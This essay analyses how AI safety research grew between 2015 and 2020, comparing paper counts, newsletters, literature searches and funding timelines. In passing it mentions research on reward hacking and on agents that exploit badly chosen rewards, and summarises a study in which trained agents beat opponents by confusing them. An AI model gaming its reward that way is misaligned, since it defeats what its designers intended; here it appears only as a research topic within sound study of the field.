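For a full recoding, coders would start with every formal work that the compilers tagged as technical and read its methods section as well as its abstract. They would then search the roughly 760 rejected records for work on robustness, interpretability and learning from people, and decide which of it counts as AI safety. They would also record when each paper first appeared. A second person should code a share of the papers independently, since the crowd workers' results show how easily people disagree. Reporting clear and borderline cases separately would let readers see whether a trend depends on the borderline ones.

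This would still miss papers that never entered the database. The compilers searched mainly through safety organisations and safety reviews, so a relevant paper by an unaffiliated student could be absent even from the rejected records.

### After December 2020

Riedel and Deibel expected their coverage of 2020 to improve over time and hoped a graduate student might take over the work. A searchable website for the database launched in August 2021, but its data still ended in December 2020. Readers later asked about updates, but no new version with yearly counts appeared.

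Later compilers mostly built new collections. The database described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* uses an AI model to classify papers, which makes a much larger collection manageable. It begins in 2020, so it overlaps with Riedel and Deibel's main period by only one year and can't fill the gaps in the earlier years.

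## Newsletters and wider counts of safety papers

Riedel and Deibel assembled their bibliography mostly in retrospect, whereas Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at CHAI, recorded research as it came out. His *Alignment Newsletter* summarised new safety research from April 2018 onward, and everything in it went into a public spreadsheet. Other researchers searched the general scientific literature instead of relying on insiders. Their totals run into the thousands, and most of the difference comes from what they counted as AI safety.

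### How Shah chose and recorded papers

In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah explained that he found material through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a website that recommends preprints. By then, Twitter was showing him more attention-grabbing and less academic material. Arxiv Sanity, his main source of academic papers, had almost stopped being useful, and he did not know why. A dip in academic papers in the spreadsheet around that time could therefore be due to worse recommendations from the site.

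Shah wrote in the comments under the *One Year Retrospective* that he needed about five minutes to decide whether an item belonged in the newsletter. At that rate, screening 500 articles would take about 42 hours. Reading and summarising took much longer. Each issue took him about 15 hours, and two other writers, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, added between two and five hours. Shah spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter in its first year.

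The spreadsheet groups entries by topic and links to the issue each one appeared in. Many entries have a summary and a separate opinion. Shah thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's most important feature, because researchers usually believe the ideas in their papers matter and so tend to oversell them. The spreadsheet also lists a few papers he never sent out.

These topics do not separate neural-network research from other work, so anyone counting neural-network papers would have to read the entries. Shah also often left out good work on agent foundations because he found it hard to understand. Agent foundations would therefore make up too small a share of the spreadsheet, and everything else too large a share, even if he had covered the rest of the field perfectly.

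The newsletter was not independent of the sources already discussed. Larks read and praised it, and its issue *AN 130 A new AI x-risk podcast and reviews of the field* summarised Larks's 2020 review. Shah believed that the searchable website for Riedel and Deibel's database contained every article the newsletter had covered up to a certain date.

### Why the counts partly measure the editors' time

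In 2019 Shah expected the volume of safety research to outgrow his capacity to summarise it, but he planned to keep adding links to the spreadsheet. In *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (Shah, 2021), he reported that he was summarising fewer articles per issue, even though the amount of research had grown.

Part of the reason was a change in style. In his early summaries, he mostly reported what a paper had found so that readers could decide whether to read it. In later ones, he explained the main ideas well enough that readers could skip the paper, and he sometimes gave a whole issue to one topic. The summaries became longer and fewer.

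Suppose researchers produced 400 relevant articles in one year and 600 two years later, while the number Shah summarised fell from 200 to 150. A chart of summaries would show a 25% fall while research grew by 50%. Counting links would avoid some of this error, since adding a link takes little time, but the count would still depend on what Shah noticed and considered relevant.

The schedule also varied. After about 157 weeks, the newsletter had reached only issue 145. Shah had skipped a few weeks and published only every two weeks in the summer of 2019. He returned to a weekly schedule after recruiting six more contributors. By 2021 more than half of his nine contributors had stopped writing summaries, and Shah was still producing most of the content himself. If the spreadsheet has few entries for the summer of 2019, the reason may be only that he was short of help.

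Shah's views on AI safety settled soon after the first retrospective, and he began to choose articles partly by how well they fitted those views. He warned readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's work. For example, he said, steady progress on a familiar problem, such as learning from human feedback, might be very important to the world but not worth telling other researchers about. This matters for counting neural-network papers, because as that kind of research matured, it could appear less often in the newsletter even while its output increased.

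The latest episode listed for Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, an audio version recorded by Robert Miles, dates from July 2022 and covers issue 173.

### A record that begins too late

The main events that might explain a turn towards neural networks happened before April 2018. By then, *Concrete Problems* was almost two years old, Christiano and colleagues had published their paper on human preferences, and Open Philanthropy had made its first large grants to CHAI and OpenAI. Shah said in 2019 that his spreadsheet had no content from before 2018.

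A record that starts after a change can show the new level but not when the change happened. If neural-network papers had made up 10% of technical safety research in 2015, 30% in 2016 and 50% from 2017 onwards, the spreadsheet would show a flat line at 50%. It would show the same line if the share had been 50% since 2010, or if it had jumped from 10% to 50% in January 2018. Someone who assumed that the share before 2018 was close to zero would date the change to the newsletter's first issue.

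The spreadsheet is more useful for later years. For example, Shah covered both formal papers and blog posts, so it could help test whether the fall in formal papers from 2019 to 2020 came from researchers moving to blog posts. A reader would still have to allow for the fact that he became more selective over the same two years.

### What Shah's 2018–19 review leaves out

Shah also wrote a long survey of the field, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, which covers public work from 2019 and some from 2018. He chose from roughly 500 articles and linked to more than 300.

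Shah barely covered interpretability, adversarial examples, uncertainty estimation or assured autonomy (guaranteeing that self-directed systems behave safely), mainly because he had not followed those areas closely enough to summarise them. All four include a great deal of work on trained networks. He also concentrated on articles with a new conceptual insight, and left out or only briefly linked to papers whose main result was a better score on some measure. He thought such papers were important but had little to say about them beyond the improvement. The papers excluded for this reason are also mostly empirical, since an argument about decision theory has no score to improve.

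The survey does have a short passage on adversarial examples, and one such passage can represent a very large literature. It describes research showing that adversarial examples arise at least partly from real statistical patterns in the data. A network can use these patterns to classify new images correctly, but small changes to an image can destroy them.

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a CSET study by Toner and Acharya (2022), found 4,406 papers in a group devoted almost entirely to adversarial examples and 3,521 in another on making machine-learning models easier to understand. Based on samples, Toner and Acharya judged about 96% of the first group and 86% of the second to be relevant, which implies roughly 4,200 and 3,000 papers. These totals cover many years, but if only a tenth of the 7,200 relevant papers dated from 2018 and 2019, adding them would more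 than double Shah's pool of 500 articles, and nearly all the new entries would concern neural networks.

Most of those papers would fail Riedel and Deibel's test of motive, but if even 2% of the 7,200 passed, that would be 144 papers, more than the 92 formal technical papers in their database for all of 2019. Estimates of neural-network safety research therefore depend heavily on how one counts papers from the two areas that Shah mostly skipped.

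Two smaller features make the review hard to compare with funding figures. Shah usually linked to a blog post even when a paper on the same work existed, so counting the links does not give the number of papers. He also left the names of researchers and organisations out of the text, so a reader has to open each link to find out who paid for the work.

### The 95 papers after "Concrete Problems"

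In December 2017, Larks welcomed about 95 papers addressing the call in *Concrete Problems*, a figure that covers the years the newsletter missed. The 17 organisations tracked in Riedel and Deibel's bibliography produced between about 19 and 39 formal technical papers a year from 2016 to 2018, or 29 to 59 over the 18 months between *Concrete Problems* and Larks's review. Larks's figure is at least one and a half times that 18-month total.

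Larks did not describe a procedure for deciding which papers addressed the call, and the figure looks like a count of papers that cited *Concrete Problems*. The review's bibliography supports this reading, since it includes machine-learning papers that the review does not discuss, such as one on protecting neural networks from errors in computer storage. A paper may cite *Concrete Problems* because it tackles one of the five problems, or to support an introductory remark that AI systems should be safe.

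Larks discussed DropoutDAgger, a method by Menda and colleagues in which a system learns from an expert and may explore on its own as long as it does not stray too far from what the expert would do. The method fits the problem of safe exploration in *Concrete Problems*, but Larks was unsure how much credit Amodei and colleagues could take. It largely extended a method for self-driving cars that Zhang and Cho had posted in May 2016, a month before *Concrete Problems* came out. This line of research would probably have continued without *Concrete Problems*.

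A citation count also cannot compare the amount of research before and after the cited paper appeared. The number of papers citing *Concrete Problems* was zero in May 2016 and could only rise afterwards, even if the amount of research on its five problems had stayed the same. Measuring its effect would require counting papers on those problems for several years before and after June 2016, whether or not they cited it.

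The figure shows that many researchers outside the safety organisations had heard of the paper within 18 months. Larks also had the impression that many unaffiliated people were now working at least tangentially on safety.

### Searching the general literature

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, tried to measure the field without starting from an existing list. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of scholarly publications, and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas, including interpretability, adversarial robustness, fairness, privacy, AI policy and value alignment. They adjusted the search terms on Scopus until about 90% of a sample of results were relevant, then used the same terms in all three databases.

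Juric and colleagues found that safety research had increased significantly since 2015. Interpretability contributed most to the increase, and adversarial robustness also grew strongly. Work on value alignment and safe exploration was growing from a smaller base. There was much less work on the topics most closely tied to advanced AI, such as reward hacking (when a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted) and whether people can interrupt a system. Juric and colleagues suggested that some organisations might be keeping research on those topics private. There were hardly any AI policy papers until 2018.

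A 90% success rate in the sample shows that few results were off-topic, but not how many relevant papers the search missed or how many results concerned the dangers of advanced AI. The only search term for adversarial robustness was "adversarial examples". Most of the searches covered every field of a record, which in Scopus includes the titles in the reference list. A paper could match because it cited earlier work on adversarial examples, much as a paper could enter Larks's count by citing *Concrete Problems*. Papers mentioning superintelligence and risk fell under AI ethics rather than technical safety.

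The most common keywords suggest how far the results reach beyond neural networks:

| Keyword | Number of articles |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3,052 |
| Deep learning | 1,910 |
| Decision trees | 1,017 |
| Fuzzy systems | 929 |
| Genetic algorithms | 738 |

Decision trees, fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms are older techniques that need no neural network. Together they appear as keywords 2,684 times, more often than deep learning, although one article can have several. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most technical papers of any journal, with 249. Juric and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to near-term uses in areas such as transport, medicine and robotics. Their study is good evidence that interest in reliable and understandable AI rose after 2015, but weak evidence about research motivated by advanced AI.

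Toner and Acharya used citations to reduce their dependence on particular phrases. CSET had already sorted a large collection of research publications into clusters of papers that cited one another. Toner and Acharya took search terms from three documents on AI safety and looked for clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained one of the terms. They found 42, read the titles of 20 to 30 prominent papers in each, and kept 13 clusters. Then they read a random sample of titles and abstracts from these and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of papers were relevant. The remaining eight contained 15,197 papers.

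| Area | Clusters | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 |

This method can find a relevant paper that uses none of the expected words, as long as it cites the same work as the other papers in its cluster. It can also miss a relevant paper that is grouped with papers on another topic. Toner and Acharya gave the example of reward learning with deep reinforcement learning, which might fall into a general deep reinforcement learning cluster. The paper by Christiano and colleagues on human preferences is research of this kind, so the method could miss some of the work that best fits the definition of a neural-network safety paper.

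In 2019 Shah estimated that most of the field's technical, strategy and policy researchers together made up only 100 to 200 of the newsletter's 889 subscribers. If 200 people had written all 15,197 papers in this count, they would have written about 76 each on average. Nearly all of the papers must therefore have come from researchers whom Shah did not consider part of the field.

The clusters still help show when the research grew. The robustness clusters had almost no papers before 2014, grew slowly from around 2015 and grew rapidly from around 2017. Toner and Acharya linked the start of this growth to two papers from 2014 and 2015 that introduced adversarial examples. The second had more than 6,000 citations by the time of their study. Output in the United States and China rose rapidly between 2018 and 2020. None of the large safety grants described earlier went to China, so something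 else must explain the growth there.

Interpretability research grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s, with the European Union close behind the United States. Toner and Acharya suggested that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's 2016 privacy law, might be one reason. Lawyers disagreed about whether it gave people a right to an explanation of decisions made by machine learning, but the possibility alone could have encouraged research. The law and, in the other area, a surprising discovery about neural networks are plausible causes of growth that have nothing to do with safety donors.

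In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used AITopics, an archive of research papers and news about AI, to compare safety issues with the kinds of AI system and technique they applied to. They found that safety papers tended to peak after the paradigm they concerned, and concluded that safety research did not anticipate new technology well enough. On this account, one would expect safety research on neural networks to lag behind the success of deep learning in 2012, even with generous funding.

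A peak is an awkward measure here because neural-network research was still growing quickly in 2020, so its safety literature could not yet have peaked after it. The general pattern supports the idea that safety researchers follow the technology, but it does not show whether the usual delay is two years or ten. A lack of money could be one cause of the delay.

*Researching Alignment Research*, by Kirchner and colleagues, focused much more closely on the field's own writing. They collected 707 preprints, along with 2,138 posts from the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, and found growth from fewer than 20 items in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. However, three-quarters of the items are forum posts, and the forum opened only in 2018, so some of the increase comes from researchers posting ideas there that they might earlier have put in emails or on personal blogs. Shah also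 wrote that the amount he wanted to cover had gone up, especially after the forum's launch.

The starting figure also looks low beside the 19 to 39 formal technical papers a year in the 2020 bibliography. If the collection missed much of the early work, it exaggerates the growth. Six researchers each had more than 60 articles in the collection, according to its forum summary, *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, so one of them starting or stopping could noticeably change a yearly total.

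### Growth compared with machine learning as a whole

Every count so far is limited as a measure of changing priorities because machine-learning researchers were publishing many more papers overall in these years. If a field goes from 40 safety papers among 4,000 to 120 among 16,000, the number of safety papers triples but their share falls from 1% to 0.75%. Juric and colleagues listed the growing number of places to publish among the limitations of their study.

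NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, gives a simple yearly measure of the larger field:

| Year | Papers accepted at NeurIPS | Compared with 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 570 | 1.0 |
| 2017 | about 680 | 1.2 |
| 2018 | about 1,010 | 1.8 |
| 2019 | about 1,430 | 2.5 |
| 2020 | about 1,900 | 3.3 |

Comparing Riedel and Deibel's counts with these totals shows whether safety papers grew faster or slower than machine learning. It does not give safety papers' true share of the totals, because most of them appeared elsewhere. The next table uses formal technical papers from the 17 organisations, with the estimated range for 2016 to 2018.

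| Period | Safety papers a year | Safety papers per 1,000 NeurIPS papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | 19 to 39 | 25 to 52 |
| 2019 | 73 | 51 |
| 2020 | 50 | 26 |

Depending on the earlier figure used, output rose two- to fourfold by 2019, but relative to the size of NeurIPS it either doubled or did not change. In 2020, papers from the 17 organisations fell by 32% in number and by almost half relative to the conference. All formal technical papers, including those from outside the 17, fell by 11% in number and by about a third in relative terms.

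Papers discovered late would not fully reverse this result. Even if the 17 organisations produced 73 papers in both years, the ratio for 2020 would be 38 per 1,000, still a quarter below 2019. To grow as fast as NeurIPS, they would have needed 97 papers in 2020.

The number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv grew even faster than the conference. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2021 counted 5,478 in 2015 and 34,736 in 2020. If growth was steady, the number rose about 4.4-fold between 2016 and 2020. Over the same period, the neural-network safety papers in Larks's bibliographies, including borderline cases, rose from three to 13, a 4.3-fold increase and almost the same rate as AI preprints in general. The clear cases alone grew faster, from one to six, but one more clear case in 2016 would have made the increase threefold, slower than preprints.

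Safety research can look much more successful when it is compared with all AI publications instead. The *AI Index Report* for 2022 counted about 162,000 of these worldwide in 2010 and 334,000 in 2021, so the total only doubled in eleven years. This larger literature includes journals and topics that the deep-learning boom affected less, so almost any count of safety papers rises quickly beside it. The comparison makes sense for Juric and colleagues, who searched the same broad literature, but not for a list of preprints by machine-learning researchers.

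The best way to compare safety papers with all AI papers is to count both in the same collection. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at CSET, did this for 2017 to 2022. It found about 30,000 articles related to AI safety, roughly 2% of all AI research. Yearly output of these articles rose 315%, to about four times its 2017 level. AI research as a whole grew much less than fourfold, so the safety share must have risen. A later edition covering 2018 to 2023 again put the share at about 2%.

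The observatory's broad count rose as a share of AI research, while the output of the 17 organisations did not keep pace with machine learning research in 2020. Both can be true because the observatory's definition includes much of the robustness and interpretability research that the bibliography excludes. Researchers outside the safety organisations produced most of that work, and their numbers grew with the rest of machine learning.

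Safety funding could have had an effect even if safety papers remained a constant share of AI papers. When a field expands quickly, new researchers tend to go where there are jobs and citations, so the share might have fallen without grants. But the general growth of AI research leaves less of the increase in safety papers to explain. If neural-network safety papers rose sixfold while AI preprints rose 4.4-fold, growth at the same rate as AI preprints would account for 3.4 of the five additional safety papers per original one. The other 1.6 would be left for donors, company hiring and changes in researchers' interests to explain.

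## Did the money come before the neural-network papers?

Yearly totals can't show whether donors' money came before the research, because they group a January paper with a December award from the same year. Individual papers have exact dates, and many list their funders. Ten papers posted between June 2016 and October 2019 cover four of the main groups doing this research. They are prominent examples rather than a random sample, so they show which groups published early and who funded them, but not how much research there was in total.

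### The early papers and who paid for them

*Concrete Problems* had both company and philanthropic support. Amodei and his five co-authors thanked Google Brain for encouraging them to publish, and Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy for helpful discussions. The paper appeared two months before Open Philanthropy made its first large AI award. One co-author, Paul Christiano, held a grant from FLI's 2015 round and did a minority of his work as a contractor for Theiss Research and at OpenAI. Some of the ideas came from earlier informal essays by two of the six.

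Christiano and colleagues worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, three at each, and named no outside funder for their paper on human preferences. "Company funding" only loosely describes OpenAI's money in 2017, when it was still a non-profit funded by donations. Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million in March 2017, three months before the paper came out. The award probably came too late to have started the project. Amodei and Jack Clark had already written for OpenAI in 2016 about agents that exploit badly chosen rewards.

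*Trial without Error* (2017) followed a month later and was largely the work of researchers at FHI. A person watched an agent learn Atari games and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe, and a second neural network learned to imitate the person's decisions. The main drawback was the amount of human time required. In Space Invaders, the agent stayed on one side of the screen, and the researchers estimated that someone would have to label its actions for 70 hours to cover the rest. They avoided this by starting the agent in different places. An FLI grant supported everyone on the paper, and FHI also contributed.

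Two Berkeley papers dealt with reward design. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked how a robot should interpret a reward whose designer had not foreseen every situation. They acknowledged support from CHAI, Open Philanthropy, FLI, the US Air Force's research office and a US National Science Foundation fellowship. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate reward for each environment and then combines them. Its funding came partly from the Air Force and Open Philanthropy. Both problems arise with or without a neural network, so the papers are borderline cases.

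The companies published two more papers in these years. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) offered a common set of tests when no comprehensive one existed. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The paper's one basic experiment used images of handwritten digits, and debate in ordinary language remained a proposal.

By 2019 researchers at CHAI were also training deep networks. For *Adversarial Policies* (2019) they trained agents to beat skilled opponents in simulated robot games. The agents won by confusing their opponents, in one case making the other robot fall over without touching it, and the opponents did better when they could not see the agent's position. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained with a model of human play cooperated better with people in a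 cooking game. In autumn 2019, OpenAI applied its human-preference method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The models learned to continue a text in a chosen style from very little data, but they mostly copied from the articles they were summarising.

The table sorts the ten papers by the funding they acknowledge, or by employer for the papers from company teams.

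| Paper | Date | Main group | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | June 2016 | Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford, Berkeley | Company and philanthropic |
| Christiano and colleagues | June 2017 | OpenAI, DeepMind | Company |
| *Trial without Error* | July 2017 | FHI | Philanthropic |
| *Inverse Reward Design* | November 2017 | CHAI | Philanthropic and government |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | November 2017 | DeepMind | Company |
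| *AI safety via debate* | May 2018 | OpenAI | Company |
| *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* | June 2018 | Berkeley | Philanthropic and government |
| *Adversarial Policies* | May 2019 | CHAI | None named |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | September 2019 | OpenAI | Company |
| *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* | October 2019 | CHAI | Philanthropic and government |

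Acknowledgements are an imperfect guide to a paper's funding. *Adversarial Policies* thanks thirteen people and no funder, although its code is in CHAI's repository and CHAI depended heavily on grants. A search for "Open Philanthropy" in the text of papers would miss it. BERI's help is even easier to miss because it often goes unacknowledged.

The three Berkeley papers that credit Open Philanthropy also credit the US government, so they don't show what would have happened without the foundation.

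### Awards, spending, hiring and papers on one timeline

For years up to 2017, the spending column gives an estimate for the whole field. Nobody produced a comparable total for 2018 or 2019, so the later rows give the combined spending of MIRI and CHAI.

| Year | Main awards | Spending | Companies | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | July: FLI, about $7m | $3.3m | December: OpenAI launches | – |
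| 2016 | August: CHAI $5.6m, MIRI $0.5m | $6.6m | December: five or six full-time safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain | June: Amodei and colleagues |
| 2017 | March: OpenAI $30m, FHI $2.0m. July: Montreal $2.4m. October: MIRI $3.75m | $10.5m (forecast) | – | June: Christiano and colleagues. July: *Trial without Error*. November: *Inverse Reward Design*, *AI Safety Gridworlds* |
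| 2018 | May: first PhD fellowships, Ought $0.5m | MIRI and CHAI $5.2m | – | May: *AI safety via debate*. June: *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* |
| 2019 | January: CSET $55m. February: MIRI $2.7m | MIRI and CHAI $8.05m | March: OpenAI creates a capped-profit company | May: *Adversarial Policies*. September: *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. October: *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* |
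| 2020 | About $19m from Open Philanthropy | MIRI and CHAI $9.15m | – | September: OpenAI's paper on learning to summarise |

Some philanthropic money came first. FLI announced its grants almost a year before *Concrete Problems* appeared. Open Philanthropy made its large awards later, to CHAI two months after the paper and to OpenAI nine months after it.

Company hiring fits the dates of the next papers more closely. Most of DeepMind's safety researchers joined at the very end of 2016. The paper on human preferences came out about six months later, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* about eleven months later. CHAI posted *Inverse Reward Design* fifteen months after receiving its award. By then, OpenAI and DeepMind had shown that people could train deep networks by comparing video clips.

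Small dating errors can change this order. The *Timeline of AI safety* puts *AI Safety Gridworlds* in March 2017, eight months too early. That date would place the paper before the human-preferences paper and in the same month as the award to OpenAI.

### How long a grant takes to produce a paper

Five of the ten papers acknowledge funding from FLI or Open Philanthropy, so we can roughly measure the time between award and paper for those five. One paper acknowledges both funders, so it appears twice. The figures assume that the Open Philanthropy money came from CHAI's 2016 award.

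| Award | Paper | Months from award to preprint |
|---|---|---|
| FLI, July 2015 | Amodei and colleagues | 11 |
| FLI, July 2015 | *Trial without Error* | 24 |
| FLI, July 2015 | *Inverse Reward Design* | 28 |
| CHAI, August 2016 | *Inverse Reward Design* | 15 |
| CHAI, August 2016 | *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* | 22 |
| CHAI, August 2016 | *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* | 38 |

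The median lag between funding and paper is 23 months. CHAI's award ran until 2021, but the list stops in 2019, and including the later CHAI papers would lengthen the average lag. *Inverse Reward Design* has a lag of 28 or 15 months, depending on which funder gets the credit.

Boyack and Jordan's *Metrics Associated with NIH Funding* (2011) matched papers to grants from the US National Institutes of Health and found a longer lag, with a median of three years between a new grant and publication. Biomedical experiments and journal review are slow, whereas machine-learning researchers post preprints as soon as they finish. A reasonable guess is therefore two to three years for a university safety group, and less for a company that hires people with the right skills and already has the computers they need.

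With a lag of that length, the peak in technical papers in 2019 would fit the awards of 2016 and 2017. But the peak would also fit growth in machine learning as a whole, and a proper estimate has to separate the two. The usual method treats the papers of one year as a weighted sum of spending in that year and earlier ones:

Pₜ = b + w₀Sₜ + w₁Sₜ₋₁ + w₂Sₜ₋₂ + w₃Sₜ₋₃ + eₜ

Here Pₜ is the number of papers in year t, Sₜ is spending in that year, and b is the number of papers that would appear without any of this money. Each weight is the number of papers that a million dollars yields after a certain delay, so w₂ = 3 would mean three papers two years later. The term eₜ is random variation.

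The formula has five unknowns (b and four weights), and the years 2016 to 2020 provide only five equations. Some set of values will therefore normally fit the data perfectly, even if the paper counts are replaced with unrelated numbers. The formula also requires spending data back to 2013, but the earliest estimate is for 2014.

Dropping some weights doesn't solve the problem when spending grows steadily. Suppose spending doubles every year and reaches $8 million, $16 million and $32 million in the last three years, when researchers publish 8, 16 and 32 papers. One paper for every million dollars spent the same year explains these numbers exactly. So do two papers per million spent a year earlier, or four papers per million spent two years earlier:

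1 × 32 = 2 × 16 = 4 × 8 = 32.

Which case is right matters a lot to a donor, because an extra million buys one paper in the first case and four in the last. We can't tell from the data which is right while spending keeps doubling, and actual spending came close to that, growing by 87% in 2015 and 100% in 2016.

A sudden change in funding would make it easier to estimate how long papers lag behind spending. If spending fell in one year and papers fell two years later, the two-year weight would stand out. The clearest drop in spending at a group that published neural-network papers was CHAI's in 2020, but the pandemic caused that drop and could also have reduced CHAI's papers directly.

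Correlations are no better, because any two series that rise over the same years will correlate. MIRI's spending from 2016 to 2020 has a correlation of 0.99 with the number of papers accepted at NeurIPS, where 1 is the maximum, but MIRI plainly did not cause the conference to grow. Statisticians often remove a steady trend by comparing yearly changes instead. Five years give only four changes, and these still correlate at 0.82. Four pairs of random numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 18% of the time.

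A convincing estimate would therefore need each group's monthly spending and a full list of its papers, dated by first appearance and including those that name no funder. It would also need similar groups that received no new money, for comparison. FLI's round comes closest to providing them, since FLI turned down most of its nearly 300 applicants. Someone could check how many neural-network safety papers the rejected teams later published, although FLI presumably chose the stronger proposals.

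### Where money and papers came apart

MIRI is the clearest case of money without public neural-network research. Its spending more than quadrupled between 2016 and 2020, yet it led none of the clear neural-network safety papers in either year's review.

MIRI's secrecy limits what follows from this, because after November 2018 it may have done neural-network work that it never released. The two years before the secrecy policy are more informative. MIRI had announced in 2016 that it would do more on machine learning, and it was still publishing most of its work. It published few neural-network papers in those two years, so a larger budget evidently did not turn its group of mathematicians into a deep-learning laboratory in that time.

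Company teams, by contrast, published early and didn't depend mainly on safety grants. The experiments were also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage. AI Impacts assumed that a company researcher costs $300,000 a year. At that rate, three months' work by each of the six co-authors would cost $450,000, enough for more than 7,000 such runs. Training one attacker for *Adversarial Policies* took about eight hours on four processor cores.

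Before 2019, a funder who wanted more of this research mainly had to pay people. Costs rose as the work moved to language models. For their 2020 paper on summaries, OpenAI's researchers paid contractors by the hour instead of using cheaper online crowd workers. Readers on average preferred the resulting summaries to ones written by people, a large improvement on the previous year's summaries, which were copied sentences. OpenAI paid for the 2020 work after opening itself to investors.

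Open Philanthropy's PhD fellowships, for example, funded people who already knew machine learning. The foundation announced the first seven fellows in May 2018. In late 2020 Larks scanned the abstracts on their websites and found that over half had no safety-relevant publications from 2019 or 2020. Only one had co-written a paper that Larks considered highly relevant. The 2019 class cost about $291,000 per student. At that price, four fellows without a safety paper would account for about $1.2 million of recorded safety funding.

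Larks's result does not show that the fellowships failed. Open Philanthropy deliberately did not restrict them to safety, and told Larks that they were partly meant to build a community. Larks looked after two and a half years, less than the three-year median for NIH grants and well before most of the students would have finished their degrees. A broader definition of safety might also have included more of their papers. The result does show that recorded safety funding and safety research can differ for years, even when the recipients are capable of doing the research.

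University groups provide the best evidence that grants led to papers. *Trial without Error* appeared two years after its FLI grant, and CHAI published steadily after 2016. In 2020 CHAI led two of the six clear neural-network safety papers in Larks's bibliography. Stuart Russell had not planned to announce CHAI without substantial new money, so the award very likely made a difference.

Russell's group was already studying how machines can learn what people want before the award. By the middle of 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues had written *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a mathematical treatment of the problem. The clearest examples of the group's work on deep networks in the table date from 2019, almost three years after the award, so the shift to deep networks was not immediate.

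Engineering help may be one reason for the turn. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy gave BERI about $400,000, partly to provide contract workers for CHAI. In January 2019 it added $250,000 for machine-learning engineers. *Adversarial Policies* came out four months after the second award, and the paper on the cooking game came out nine months after it. If BERI's engineers made such experiments possible, a fairly small grant changed the kind of research CHAI did. Two papers are weak evidence for this, and the first may have been under way before anyone hired an engineer.

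### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations for the late turn to neural networks make different predictions about what should come first and who should write the papers.

| Explanation | What should come before the papers | Who should write them |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of money | New grants or budgets | Groups with new money, and few others |
| Theoretical outlook | A change of view, or new people | Newcomers, while the older groups stay with theory even as they grow |
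| Immature technology | New tools or models | Anyone with access to the tools, whoever pays |
| Shortage of researchers | Hiring, often while money sits unspent | The same few people, wherever they work |

The best evidence that the money came first is FLI's 2015 grant round, which drew more good proposals than Musk's donation could cover. Within a year the round was supporting part of the work on *Concrete Problems*, and within two it had led to *Trial without Error*. If donations to OpenAI also count, money came before nearly every paper in the table.

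The broad claim that funding led to the papers is hard to disprove, because researchers almost always need a salary before they write, but some narrower versions are false. Open Philanthropy's large awards cannot have started the turn to neural networks, because *Concrete Problems* came before them. Extra money also did not reliably produce neural-network papers, as MIRI and the fellows show. There is no way to test whether CHAI would have published the same papers without its main donor, because no similar centre lacked such a donor.

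The early field's theoretical outlook is a better explanation than money for who wrote the neural-network papers. Amodei and colleagues described MIRI's safety research as more philosophical than their own and noted that it had not focused much on modern machine learning. As this explanation would lead us to expect, MIRI then grew fast but continued its own line of research, while newcomers at companies and universities wrote most of the neural-network papers.

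FHI is an exception. It was one of the two organisations that made up the field in 2014, but in 2017 it supported experiments with deep networks on Atari games, so an older group could change direction. The outlook of two small non-profits also can't explain why nobody else did the work. MIRI could not have stopped DeepMind, whose founders included people worried about advanced AI, from publishing safety experiments in 2013. Testing the explanation further would require knowing what early researchers would have done with bigger budgets before 2014, which no record can show.

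Of the possible explanations for the timing, new technology has the most support. Researchers had been teaching machines from human ratings and rankings since at least 2011. Christiano and colleagues noted that one earlier line of work handled only movements with four degrees of freedom or small simulated worlds, and relied on hand-chosen features. They scaled the idea up to Atari games and robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, using learning algorithms from 2015 and 2016 and OpenAI's Gym, a set of standard test environments released in 2016, about a year before their paper.

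Later papers fit the same pattern. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and had fine-tuned language models on human preferences by September. *Adversarial Policies* attacked game-playing agents whose trained networks OpenAI had released in 2018, so a university group depended on a company's models. *AI safety via debate* went no further than images of digits, partly because the models of 2018 could not hold a serious argument. The broader finding that safety papers peak after the AI paradigm they concern also fits this pattern.

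New tools made these experiments possible, but researchers also had to want to run them. Gym was free, and thousands of machine-learning researchers could have done the experiments on an ordinary budget, but very few did so with advanced AI in mind. The tools alone don't explain the timing either, because deep networks had been learning Atari games since 2013, three or four years before these papers.

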